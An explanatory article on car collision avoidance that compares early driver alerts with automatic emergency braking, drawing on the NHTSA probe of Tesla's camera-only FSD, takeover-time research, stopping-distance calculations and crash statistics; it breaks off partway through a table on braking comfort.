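# Warning the driver or braking automatically: how to choose when a car's safety system sees trouble

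## The choice between an early alert and automatic braking

A collision avoidance system uses sensors and software in a car to detect a likely crash and try to prevent it, mainly by alerting the driver, who then brakes or steers, or by applying the brakes itself. Many cars do both, alerting the driver first and braking a moment later. The choice has become harder as cars control more of their own steering and speed, because the danger may now come from the software as well as the road.

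A car is heading west at 90 km/h on a winter afternoon. It is using *supervised driver assistance*, which means the system steers and controls the speed while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. A van is 100 metres ahead, moving at the same speed. The road bends, low sun shines straight into the camera, and the software that detects vehicles loses the van, so the system holds 90 km/h. Three seconds later the van starts to slow for a queue. By the time the van is down to 36 km/h, the gap is 60 metres and shrinking by 15 metres every second. The *time to collision* is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or direction. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives 4 seconds.

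Suppose the car alerts the driver as soon as the glare spoils the image, about 12 seconds before a collision would occur. The driver looks up, squints, finds the van, and slows down about as gently as the van does. The passengers may not notice. The *lead time* is the time from the alert to the moment when the danger can no longer be avoided. Here it is slightly shorter than 12 seconds, because in the last second or so even full braking comes too late.

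Now suppose there is no alert, but the car has a radar that the sun does not affect and an emergency system that brakes when the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds. The gap is then about 22 metres. Braking almost as hard as a dry road allows slows the car to the van's speed in about two seconds, with a few metres to spare. Nobody is hurt, but the seat belts lock, loose objects slide forward, and the driver behind has to brake just as hard.

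With neither an early alert nor automatic braking, the car hits the van at a speed difference of 54 km/h unless the driver happens to look up in time. The result is the same if the emergency braking depends on the camera that the sun has just washed out.

In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a supervised system that relies on cameras alone, to an Engineering Analysis. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The document that opened the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency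 had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified through Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

These are an investigator's concerns, not a finding of defect. Tesla concluded that a later update to its visibility-detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects the count is too low, because gaps in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying all crashes in the same way.

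### From sensor to brake

The safety system goes from sunlight to braking in four steps, and each later step uses only the output of the one before it.

The system senses the road usually with a camera, often with a radar, and sometimes with a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception software then turns the raw image or echo into a list of objects, with a position and a speed for each. In current cars this is typically a *learned component*, software trained on data, such as a neural network that detects vehicles or plans a path. The next step, the threat estimate, works out whether the car is on course to hit any of these objects, and how soon. The last step is the decision to act. At a longer time to collision, the system issues a *collision warning*, an alert that the car may soon hit something ahead. At a shorter one, it triggers *automatic emergency braking* (AEB),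 which applies the brakes hard, without the driver, when the system judges a collision imminent.

An error in perception affects every later step. If perception drops the van, the threat estimate cannot include a time to collision with it, so the system neither warns nor brakes, even though every later step has worked correctly. If perception reports an object where there is only a shadow, the result can be a *false alarm*, an alert given when nothing needed to be done, or *unneeded braking*, which drivers usually call phantom braking. Complaints about unneeded braking led NHTSA to examine 695,000 Teslas in 2022. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

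A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that can run alongside the chain. It watches a learned component during driving and estimates whether that component's output is reliable, for example from image quality or the component's own confidence. This estimate, given as a score or a status, is the *trustworthiness signal*. Tesla's "degradation detection system", the software at the centre of the NHTSA case, does this job for poor visibility. Tesla developed it when it began dropping radar in mid-2021, which left the cameras as the only source of information about the road ahead.

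A monitor has its own delays. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for each of them: the time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay on or switch off, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to the switch-off. Any slow step before the alert shortens the lead time. The letter also excludes conditions that the car can clear itself, as wipers do with ordinary rain and a change of exposure may do with light shining into the lens. A good monitor should not issue alerts for those conditions.

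When the monitor misses a problem, the system fails without alerting the driver, which is called a *silent failure*. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines silent failures in lane keeping assist, the feature that nudges a car back towards the middle of its lane, using 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 production models from three manufacturers. The data don't record whether the lane markings were visible in a given second, so the paper infers it from three imperfect signals: the status on the dashboard, the confidence of a separate camera system looking at the same road, and the driver's steering. By that estimate, the dashboard reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings had become hard to perceive, so a normal-looking display is weak evidence that perception is working. The figure rests on a statistical model and concerns lane markings, so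 it isn't direct evidence about losing sight of a van in the sun.

### Who is driving

Whether the driver should have been watching depends on the level of automation. SAE International, a standards body for engineers, sets out the standard scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. A Level 3 car drives itself under limited conditions, but the person in the driver's seat must drive when the feature requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, the car doesn't require this. Supervised driver assistance is Level 2, where "you are driving" even when your feet are off the pedals and you aren't steering, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public.

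The SAE levels describe the role that the design gives the driver, not what the driver does. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Collision warnings and AEB don't count as driving automation because they act only momentarily and leave the driver's role unchanged. SAE's simplified chart (2022) lists warnings and momentary assistance under Level 0, which means much the same thing. A car at any level can have these features.

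### Driver error and system error

Collision warnings predate self-driving software. In the late 1950s Cadillac built a prototype, the Cyclone, with radar in its nose cones to detect objects ahead, but judged it too costly to manufacture. In 1995 a team at Hughes Research Laboratories in California demonstrated a radar-based warning system for cars. Honda put automatic braking into production in 2003, on the Inspire. The system first alerted the driver with a light and a sound, then tugged the seat belt a few times, and braked once it predicted that a crash was unavoidable. Mercedes-Benz followed with partial braking in 2006 and, in 2009, full braking about 0.6 seconds before impact. Japan and the European Union have since made automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars. In the United States, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for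 Light Vehicles* (2024) set the requirement. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's review of that rule, gives September 2029 as the deadline for most manufacturers and notes that the rule also requires a collision warning.

Nearly all of this history is about driver error. The driver looks away, misjudges a distance or brakes too softly, and the machine, whose sensors are working, makes up for it. The US rule has the same aim. NIST's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Light Vehicles* (2024), an entry in a US government standards database, gives the rule's purpose as reducing deaths and injuries from crashes in which drivers do not brake, or do not brake hard enough.

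In a *system error*, the learned component is driving and makes a mistake, and the driver has to compensate. The driver does this through a *takeover*, resuming control from a system that was steering or controlling speed. One alert can't serve both this case and the reverse, in which the driver makes the mistake and the system compensates, although people often discuss them as if it could.

A collision warning is issued at the end of the processing chain, after the system has detected an object and calculated a time to collision. Under driver error, the system has located the van accurately while the driver is reading a message, so the warning can alert the driver to it. Under system error, the system has not detected the van, so a warning that depends on the same faulty perception will not sound when the driver needs it.

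The trustworthiness signal comes from a monitor that runs alongside the chain, so it doesn't depend on anything having detected the van. It can change as soon as the image deteriorates, before there is any hazard, which explains the long lead time in the opening scene. But the signal is vague. It indicates that the system may be unreliable, not whether there is danger or where. The road behind the glare will be clear most of the time, so an alert that is right about the camera can still seem to the driver like another false alarm. The signal also doesn't help with driver error, because the monitor won't detect a problem if the camera is working perfectly and the driver is asleep.

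The worst crashes probably happen when the system's perception fails while the driver is not paying attention. NHTSA suggests something similar in its letter, writing that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was their job to intervene. The agency also asks Tesla to explain a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

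### The case for each

An early alert lets the driver ease off and slow the car over several seconds, so nobody behind has to do anything sudden. With ten seconds, a driver can slow down, change lanes or drop back and wait for the glare to pass, but with one second there is little option except full braking or a swerve. Drivers also have information that the software lacks, such as that the lorry behind is far too close for a hard stop, or that the van's driver has been looking for a turning. When the learned component is at fault, the driver may see what it missed, because human eyesight has different weaknesses (though low sun is hard on both). A false alarm only makes the driver glance at the road, while unneeded braking on a motorway could cause the very crash it was meant to prevent. Early alerts are also fairer, because a supervised system leaves the driver responsible for what the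 car does, and it is hard to hold someone responsible for a failure that nothing in the car revealed.

Defenders of automatic braking can reply that an alert works only if the driver responds to it, and the driver may not. A computer can start braking in a fraction of the time that a driver needs to look up, understand the situation and move a foot, and it does the same on the thousandth trip as on the first. The drivers in the greatest danger are also the least able to respond to an alert, because they are asleep, ill or absorbed in a phone. On this view, early alerts are most helpful to drivers who were already nearly attentive.

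Waiting makes it easier to tell which threats are real. Ten seconds before a possible crash, most threats will still resolve themselves, as when the van turns off or the pedestrian stops at the kerb, but one second before, very few will. A system that acts late can therefore act rarely and be right, while one that alerts early has to warn the driver about many dangers that never arrive, until the driver starts ignoring it. The case for relying on human judgment also looks weaker here, since a startled driver with two seconds to decide may freeze or brake too gently.

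Both arguments are good, but each rests on an assumption that may not hold. An early alert helps only if the driver is ready to respond, and automatic braking helps only if the car still has a sound estimate of what is in front of it. When the driver makes the error, the car's estimate is usually sound, which favours automatic braking. When the system makes the error, its estimate is wrong, so braking helps only if something independent of the faulty component, such as a radar, still detects the obstacle. Otherwise, avoiding a collision depends on the driver, who had very little to do before the alert.

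## Calculating how early the alert must come

The alert must come early enough for the driver to respond and the car to slow down. Both times depend on speed, and school physics gives a good first estimate of them.

A car that brakes steadily from a speed v to a standstill averages v/2 on the way. If it loses speed at a rate a, stopping takes v/a seconds, and multiplying the two gives the stopping distance, v²/(2a). Until the driver's foot reaches the brake, the car keeps going at full speed, which adds v times the reaction time t. An alert about a stationary obstacle must therefore come at a distance of at least

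vt + v²/(2a)

Dividing the stopping distance, vt + v²/(2a), by the speed v gives the time to collision at which the alert must come, t + v/(2a), where t is the driver's reaction time and a is the deceleration. This includes the full reaction time but only half the braking time, v/a, because time to collision is calculated as if the car never slows down, and a car braking steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would at constant speed.

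Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) towards a truck standing in its lane. To stop in time, braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, must start about 48 m away, 1.7 s before impact. A driver who needs 1.5 s to react and then brakes half as hard, at 4 m/s², covers 42 m before braking and 96 m while braking, so the alert must come 138 m away, 5.0 s before impact. For gentle braking, at 2.5 m/s², the alert must come 196 m away, 7.1 s before impact.

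If the driver has stopped paying attention while the car steers itself, 1.5 s is an optimistic estimate of the time they need to take over. If they need 6 s, the alert must come 263 m from the truck, even with the firmer braking. If the truck is moving, the distances depend only on the closing speed. For a truck climbing a hill at 60 km/h, the closing speed is 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), and the distances are much shorter.

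| Response | Stationary truck | Truck at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking at 8 m/s², no delay | 48 m, 1.7 s | 8 m, 0.7 s |
| 1.5 s reaction, 4 m/s² | 138 m, 5.0 s | 32 m, 2.9 s |
| 1.5 s reaction, 2.5 m/s² | 196 m, 7.1 s | 41 m, 3.7 s |
| 6 s takeover, 4 m/s² | 263 m, 9.5 s | 82 m, 7.4 s |
| 6 s takeover, 2.5 m/s² | 321 m, 11.6 s | 91 m, 8.2 s |

The driver who reacts quickly is braking for most of the distance to the stationary truck, while the one who reacts slowly covers most of it before starting to brake.

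The formula needs one more term when the vehicle ahead is braking to a stop, because its stopping distance gives the car behind extra room. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, two seconds (56 m) apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s². It stops in 64 m, so the car behind has 120 m in which to stop. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² uses 96 m of that, which leaves 0.8 s to react. Even an alert given the instant the brake lights come on is too late for a driver who needs 1.5 s to react, unless they brake harder. Time to collision is a poor guide here because, at equal speeds, it is undefined until the gap starts to close.

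### How quickly drivers react

The 1.5 s in the example is a traditional figure. An influential review from 2000 put typical brake reaction times at 0.70 to 0.75 s when the driver fully expects to brake, 1.25 s for common surprises such as brake lights, and 1.5 s for events such as when something suddenly enters the car's path.

Averages like these don't show how long the slowest drivers take to react, and those drivers matter most. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers* (Rakhshan, Pishro-Nik and colleagues, 2014) uses a published curve for the reaction times of surprised drivers. On that curve, half of drivers react within 1.2 s, but the slowest 5% need more than 2.4 s and the slowest 1% more than 3.3 s.

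By that curve, about three drivers in ten take longer to react than the 1.5 s allowed for by an alert at 138 m. A driver who takes 2.4 s has some 70 m left when the braking starts, and at the planned 4 m/s² hits the truck at about 50 km/h. Braking at 5.5 m/s² would avoid the crash. A driver who takes 3.3 s narrowly fails to stop in time even with full braking. For that driver to stop at the planned 4 m/s², the alert must come at 188 m. Alerting that early produces many unnecessary alerts. In a simulation by Rakhshan and colleagues, a system with this setting gave over 60% of its warnings to drivers who would have reacted in time anyway.

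A fixed curve is a simplification, because reaction time depends on what the driver sees. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) examined recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in real traffic, in which a car, truck or bus closed in on the vehicle ahead. For each moment they estimated *looming*, which is how fast the image of the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's eye relative to the image's current size. Looming is roughly one divided by the time to collision. Drivers tended to brake soon after it passed 0.2 per second, or about 5 s to collision.

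In 142 of the cases that could be analysed, the driver looked back at the road only after looming had passed the threshold. All but one of these drivers braked within a second, and the average was 0.42 s. The 122 drivers who already had their eyes on the road varied more. Of these, 80 braked within a second after looming reached the threshold, 20 braked before it, and 22 took longer. A long "reaction time" to a brake light may therefore be mostly a wait for the threat to become obvious, followed by a fast response.

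The recordings contain only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out drivers who braked early and calmly, a bias the paper discusses. They also don't measure responses to alerts. Still, the threshold shows a problem with early alerts. In the truck example, looming reaches 0.2 per second at 139 m, almost exactly where the 138 m alert comes, so a driver who looks up sees that the truck is getting closer. The alert for gentle braking comes at 7.1 s, when looming is only 0.14 per second. A driver who looks up then may see nothing urgent and carry on for another two seconds, so the extra time helps only if the driver believes the alert before the danger is visible.

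### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time runs from the alert, or from the critical event if there is no alert, until the driver first brakes or steers. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. These averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Their mean is 2.72 s, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025).

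That range is so wide partly because the experiments used different tasks and gave people different amounts of time. In one, people took 0.87 s to brake for a bright red stop sign. In another, people given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 s on average, presumably because they had no reason to hurry. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 s for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 s. A designer therefore can't take a takeover time measured with a generous time budget and use it in the formula for an emergency, or the reverse.

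Drivers took over more slowly when they were holding a phone, were doing a task that needed their eyes, or had no earlier practice in the experiment. They took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or no request. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation rise together, so conditions that slow the average driver also make takeover times vary more between drivers. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. The 6 s in the table is therefore about one standard deviation above that group's mean, which is slow but not rare. In an experiment without any urgency, individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 s.

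Many of these experiments concern Level 3 cars, in which the driver is allowed to look away until the car signals them to take over. A driver supervising a Level 2 system should respond faster, because they are supposed to be watching the road already. But they may not be, so it isn't safe to time the alert as if they were.

Researchers recommend time budgets much longer than the takeover itself. In the experiments where Liang and colleagues could compare the two, the average takeover took 2.65 s and the recommended budget left a further 6.00 s. Most of the budget is therefore for what happens after the driver first touches the brake or the wheel. In their review, they also found that results get worse again when the request comes far too early, because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

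A common choice is 7 s of warning. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used it in a simulator at 100 km/h, with a crash blocking the road ahead. At that speed, a car travels 194 m in 7 s, nearly the same as the gentle-braking distance for the truck. Across 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, those with a better grasp of the situation responded sooner, but how well they then drove depended more on their spare mental capacity. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, likewise cite earlier research showing that reaction time only weakly predicts how well a driver controls the car in the first seconds.

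*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) supports this with data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, most of them in cars with the manufacturer's own driver assistance. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after the switch-off. Conflicts took a median of about 2.1 s to resolve, and roughly a quarter were still unresolved after 5 s.

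These figures show that the danger usually keeps growing for a while after the driver takes over. They aren't reaction times, because drivers often took over on their own initiative, with no alert from which to measure. The study also provides a check on the braking rates in the truck example. When drivers were closing in fast, their median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% went above 5 m/s². Planning for 4 m/s² therefore looks a little optimistic for the typical driver, and 8 m/s² would be reckless.

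### Early and late warnings compared

The best direct test of timing is still an experiment by Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), reported in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*. They put 120 drivers in a moving-base simulator and told them they were there to judge how realistic it felt. Now and then a voice asked the driver to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit 4 appeared in a fast stream of numbers. Twice, pressing the button also made the vehicle ahead brake hard to a stop, and other traffic made it difficult to steer around.

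A third of the drivers had no collision warning, a third had a late one and a third had an early one. For a stationary obstacle, the warning rule used the same calculation as for the truck, with a reaction time of 1.5 s and a 2 m margin. The two settings differed only in the assumed braking by the driver, which was 3.9 m/s² for the early warning and 7.4 m/s² for the late one. At 100 km/h, the early warning would sound 142 m from a stationary truck and the late one 96 m from it. In the experiment, where the vehicle ahead was braking, the early warning came an average of 0.15 s after the braking began and the late one 1.34 s after.

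Without a warning, 45.5% of the emergencies ended in a collision, compared with 22.5% with the late warning and 8.8% with the early one. About 1.2 s of extra notice prevented more than half of the collisions that remained with the late warning. The average collision speed, counting avoided crashes as zero, fell from 4.7 m/s with no warning to 1.7 m/s with the late one and 0.9 m/s with the early one, but the difference between the last two speeds was not statistically significant.

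The early warning helped only by getting drivers to release the accelerator sooner. They did so 1.35 s after the vehicle ahead began to brake, compared with 2.21 s without a warning. They didn't move to the brake pedal any faster or press it any harder, and they took longer to reach full braking (1.9 s instead of 1.4 s) because they had time to. In a second experiment, the warning also helped drivers who weren't distracted.

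Lee and colleagues also sorted the emergencies by how the driver responded. In the slowest group, 34 of the 236 sorted, drivers took 3.0 s to release the accelerator. They then moved to the brake faster than drivers in any other group, but 85% of them still crashed. In another group of 26, drivers released the accelerator after 1.1 s and braked gradually, and none crashed. Moving quickly to the brake did not make up for releasing the accelerator about two seconds later.

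After the early warning, drivers took 1.14 s to release the accelerator and a bit under half a second more to reach the brake. The 1.5 s reaction time in the rule was therefore close to the average for a distracted driver and left little allowance for slow ones. The formula also assumes that full braking starts at once. If braking builds up evenly over 1.9 s, a car going 100 km/h travels about 26 m further, nearly as much as an extra second of reaction time would add. The drivers made up for this by braking harder than the early setting assumed.

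The real-world benefit is probably smaller. Across all the groups, 38.3% of first emergencies ended in a collision, compared with 12.5% of second ones, and real drivers have seldom had a practice emergency ten minutes earlier. Some drivers in the simulator failed to act on the warning, and according to the report, more would probably fail to respond in real cars, where many warnings are unnecessary.

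A smaller experiment is closer to the truck example. In *Effect of Warning Timing on Collision Avoidance Behavior* (McGehee, Brown and colleagues, 2002), a stationary vehicle came into view directly ahead of 30 distracted drivers. The early warning allowed drivers 1.5 s to react and the late one 1.0 s, a difference of only 14 m at 100 km/h. The early warning led to fewer and milder crashes than the late warning or no warning, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only ten drivers.

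### Why the car can't simply alert earlier

These are all reasons to alert the driver as early as possible, but a collision warning is a prediction, and predictions get less accurate further into the future. If the vehicle ahead changes its acceleration by just 1 m/s², it will be half a metre from its predicted position after one second, 12.5 m after five seconds, and almost 25 m after seven.

Wang and Zhou measured something similar on real roads. They predicted the gap between two vehicles after a takeover by assuming that the one in front would keep its current acceleration. The typical error was 0.39 m over one second, 0.99 m over three and 1.84 m over five. These errors are small, but they come from cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. Prediction is harder when somebody turns off or changes lanes.

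A stationary truck doesn't change its acceleration, but the system still has to determine whether it is in the car's lane. A lane 3.5 m wide takes up about four degrees of the view at 48 m and only one degree at 196 m. At that distance on a bend, a truck parked on the hard shoulder can look exactly like one blocking the road. What the driver is about to do is also uncertain. Seven seconds from the truck, an attentive driver may have seen it and be about to brake. University of Michigan's *How to warn of impending crashes without annoying drivers?* describes research that sought an alert time after most attentive drivers would have braked but early enough to prevent the crash. Drivers who are slow to react need an earlier alert, so no single setting can suit both them and attentive drivers.

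Sensor range sets a harder limit. The forward sensor in a large field test in Michigan had a range of 650 feet (198 m), according to Banerjee and Jeihani (2021) in *Forward Collision Warning Systems*. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in 7.1 s, which is only just enough for the gentle-braking alert if the driver reacts in 1.5 s. A driver who takes 6 s to take over needs at least 263 m, which is beyond the sensor's range. At 130 km/h even the firm-braking alert must come at 217 m, so it is out of range for every driver. Newer sensors may have a longer range, but no sensor on the car can detect a truck over the brow of a hill. Radio messages between vehicles could reveal it, as Jami, Razzaghpour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms*, but only if the truck is sending them.

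A vehicle within range may still go undetected. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 97 of them, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or didn't match it. The recordings don't show which component was responsible.

An alert based on the trustworthiness signal could give the driver the nearly ten seconds that a slow takeover requires, because the signal doesn't depend on a prediction or on detecting a truck. This works only for failures that build up gradually or have warning signs, such as fog or a low sun. If the learned component suddenly loses a vehicle at close range, the driver has only the time it takes the car to close the gap.

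### Hazards too sudden for an alert

Some hazards appear less than two seconds before impact. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a street with parked vans, and a pedestrian steps out from between them 20 m ahead. The car will reach the pedestrian in 1.4 s, so a driver who takes 1.5 s to react will hit them at full speed, before starting to brake. No alert can help, because there was no pedestrian to warn about any earlier, though the system could perhaps have advised the driver to slow down near parked vans.

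Automatic braking could prevent this collision. At 8 m/s², the car stops in 12 m. If the system needs 0.3 s to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, the car travels 4 m before it starts to slow and stops 4 m short of the pedestrian.

By the same calculation, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react can stop in time by braking fully if the pedestrian steps out more than 33 m away. Between 16 m and 33 m, only automatic braking can prevent the collision, unless the driver reacts faster than average or can swerve.

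On faster roads, the usual equivalent is a car that cuts in. Sudden cut-ins made up 82 of the 749 safety-critical takeovers, or 10.9%. The other driver may give a hint, such as drifting towards the lane marking, but the system has no collision course to calculate until the car moves across. By then the gap may be only a few metres. If the other car is slower, the time to collision can start below the 1.5 s the driver needs.

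At the shortest distances, automatic braking can't prevent the collision either, though it still lowers the impact speed. If the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the car in the example hits them at about 36 km/h instead of 50.

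## What hard automatic braking prevents and what it costs

The distances for the truck and the pedestrian assume a dry road, working sensors and a system that the driver has left on. Those conditions don't always hold in real traffic, so the benefit of automatic braking has to be measured from crash records. In those records, cars with both a collision warning and AEB run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars with neither. But their occupants also experience an occasional violent stop, sometimes for no reason.

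### Crash rates with and without the systems

An early comparison came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, used police-reported crashes in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. Most of the systems were still optional extras, so Cicchino could compare cars that had them with cars of the same model that didn't. But one low-speed AEB system came as standard on two Volvo models, so Cicchino compared those Volvos with other luxury cars of similar size. That system worked only up to 19 mph (about 30 km/h) and braked without warning the driver first.

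The larger studies since then come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses it. Aukema, Berman and colleagues reported its first results in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, using data on 2.4 million vehicles involved in crashes in 13 states. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used data on 7.7 million vehicles from 16 states, with model years up to 2023.

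Neither study had data on how far each car had travelled. Both used the number of crashes in which the car was hit from behind as a stand-in for time on the road, because AEB shouldn't affect those crashes much. For example, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that in rear-end crashes on dry roads, 38.2% of the vehicles in front had AEB, but only 20.6% of the vehicles that hit them did. If AEB made no difference, the two shares should be about the same. The studies then adjust for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the type of vehicle.

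PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked the older method using odometer readings from 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups. It found a 50% reduction in crashes per mile, compared with the older method's estimate of 48% for the same vehicles.

The table shows how much less often cars with each kind of equipment ran into the vehicle ahead, compared with cars without it.

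| Source | Equipment | All crashes | Crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino | Warning alone | 27% | 20% |
| Cicchino | Low-speed AEB, no warning | 43% | 45% |
| Cicchino | Warning and AEB | 50% | 56% |
| Aukema and colleagues | Warning alone | 16% | 19% |
| Aukema and colleagues | Warning and AEB | 49% | 53% |
| PARTS, injury study | Warning and AEB | 49% | 55% (moderate or worse) |
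| PARTS, mileage study | Warning and AEB | 50% | not given |

Carmakers help direct the work of PARTS, so its figure warrants some caution, but the insurers' institute had already reached almost the same figure with different data.

A warning alone is far less effective on the road than in Lee and colleagues' simulator experiment, where every driver was distracted at the critical moment and had the warning switched on. On the road, some drivers turn it off, don't react to it, or misunderstand it. *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (Ayoub, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 62% of respondents believed that a forward collision warning would also apply the brakes. A driver who believes this may wait for the car to brake instead of braking.

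### What the comparisons can't separate

The 33-point difference between 49% and 16% doesn't measure the effect of AEB alone, because every car with AEB in the PARTS data also had a collision warning, and the brakes would have prevented some of the same crashes without it. The cars with only a warning were also partly different models. The Volvo result comes closest to measuring AEB by itself. It suggests that automatic braking without a warning can achieve most of the reduction that the two achieve together, at least in slow traffic, but part of the 43% may reflect differences between Volvos and other makes, or between their drivers.

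Choice of equipment causes a similar problem, because people who paid extra for a safety system in 2012 may have been more careful drivers to begin with. This matters less in recent data because AEB has become standard, but few new cars now lack it, so there is little to compare against. PARTS therefore adjusts its estimates for models from 2020 onwards, lowering them because new cars have fewer crashes anyway.

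The records also show only whether the car left the factory with AEB, not whether the driver kept it on. If one driver in ten had switched it off, an average reduction of 49% across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 54% for those who left it on. The PARTS injury study cannot separate injuries that AEB prevented by avoiding the crash from those it prevented by making the crash milder.

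The benefit varies with model year, crash severity and driver age. In the same study, the reduction rose from 45.5% for 2015–2017 models to 51.6% for 2021–2023 models. It was only 41.8% for crashes with a serious or fatal injury, perhaps because many of these involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. Earlier PARTS results put the reduction at 52.3% for drivers under 25 and 35.3% for those aged 75 and over.

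Ice and snow appear to reduce the benefit of AEB further. According to PARTS, on icy roads 30.5% of the vehicles that hit the one in front had AEB, compared with 36.0% of the vehicles they hit, so the large difference found on dry roads almost disappears here. Results on wet roads are much like those on dry roads. Part of the winter result may come from regional differences in how many cars have AEB, which the comparison doesn't take into account. But a smaller benefit makes sense, because no system can brake hard on ice, and snow may cover the sensors.

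The weakest result is for pedestrians, although they often leave a driver no time to react. Cars with pedestrian AEB had only 8.5% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, with a margin of error from 3.6% to 13.2%. Aukema and colleagues had found no effect. Vehicles with the feature were also overrepresented in crashes with 15- to 19-year-olds. PARTS can't explain this, but suggests that teenagers may take more risks and give the sensors less time to detect them.

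These figures are mainly about driver error, so they don't measure how well AEB protects people when the car's learned component fails.

### Measuring an uncomfortable stop

How a stop feels depends on the deceleration, which determines how hard the occupants press against their seat belts, and on the *jerk*, which determines how suddenly that pressure builds. Jerk is the rate at which the deceleration changes, measured in m/s³. A car that goes from no braking to 4 m/s² over two seconds has a jerk of 2 m/s³. If it gets there in 0.4 s, the jerk is 10 m/s³.

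A designer should measure both the benefits and the drawbacks of hard braking on the moving car. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler et al., 2026) judges comfort by the acceleration the car actually achieves, which can differ from what the software commanded. Its limits depend on driving style and allow harder braking than accelerating, because people tolerate braking better.

*Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) uses jerk limits from earlier research, which treat up to 1 m/s³ as comfortable and up to 2 m/s³ as acceptable. It labels anything higher "unsafe", which seems too strong, because a driver is right to exceed that limit when braking sharply for a child.

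Limits on jerk alone aren't enough. For *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) put 23 people in a moving simulator and gave them short pushes of 0.4 to 2 m/s², with jerks from 0.5 to 15 m/s³. A standard model of vibration explained their discomfort ratings poorly, and models that emphasise the size of the acceleration did better.

Those pushes reached only a quarter of the force of emergency braking, and there is little evidence on harder braking. In *Development of Smartphone Application for Evaluation of Passenger Comfort* (2019), five passengers marked the acceleration that made them uncomfortable during test drives. Their answers varied, and the developers set the threshold at 5 m/s², towards the lower end, but five people are too few to base a standard on.

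The next table compares these levels with ordinary and emergency braking. The last column gives the forward force on an occupant as a share of body weight.

| Deceleration | Where it occurs | Time to stop from 100 km/h | Forward force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | Strongest push in the simulator of De Winkel and colleagues | 13.9 s | 20% |
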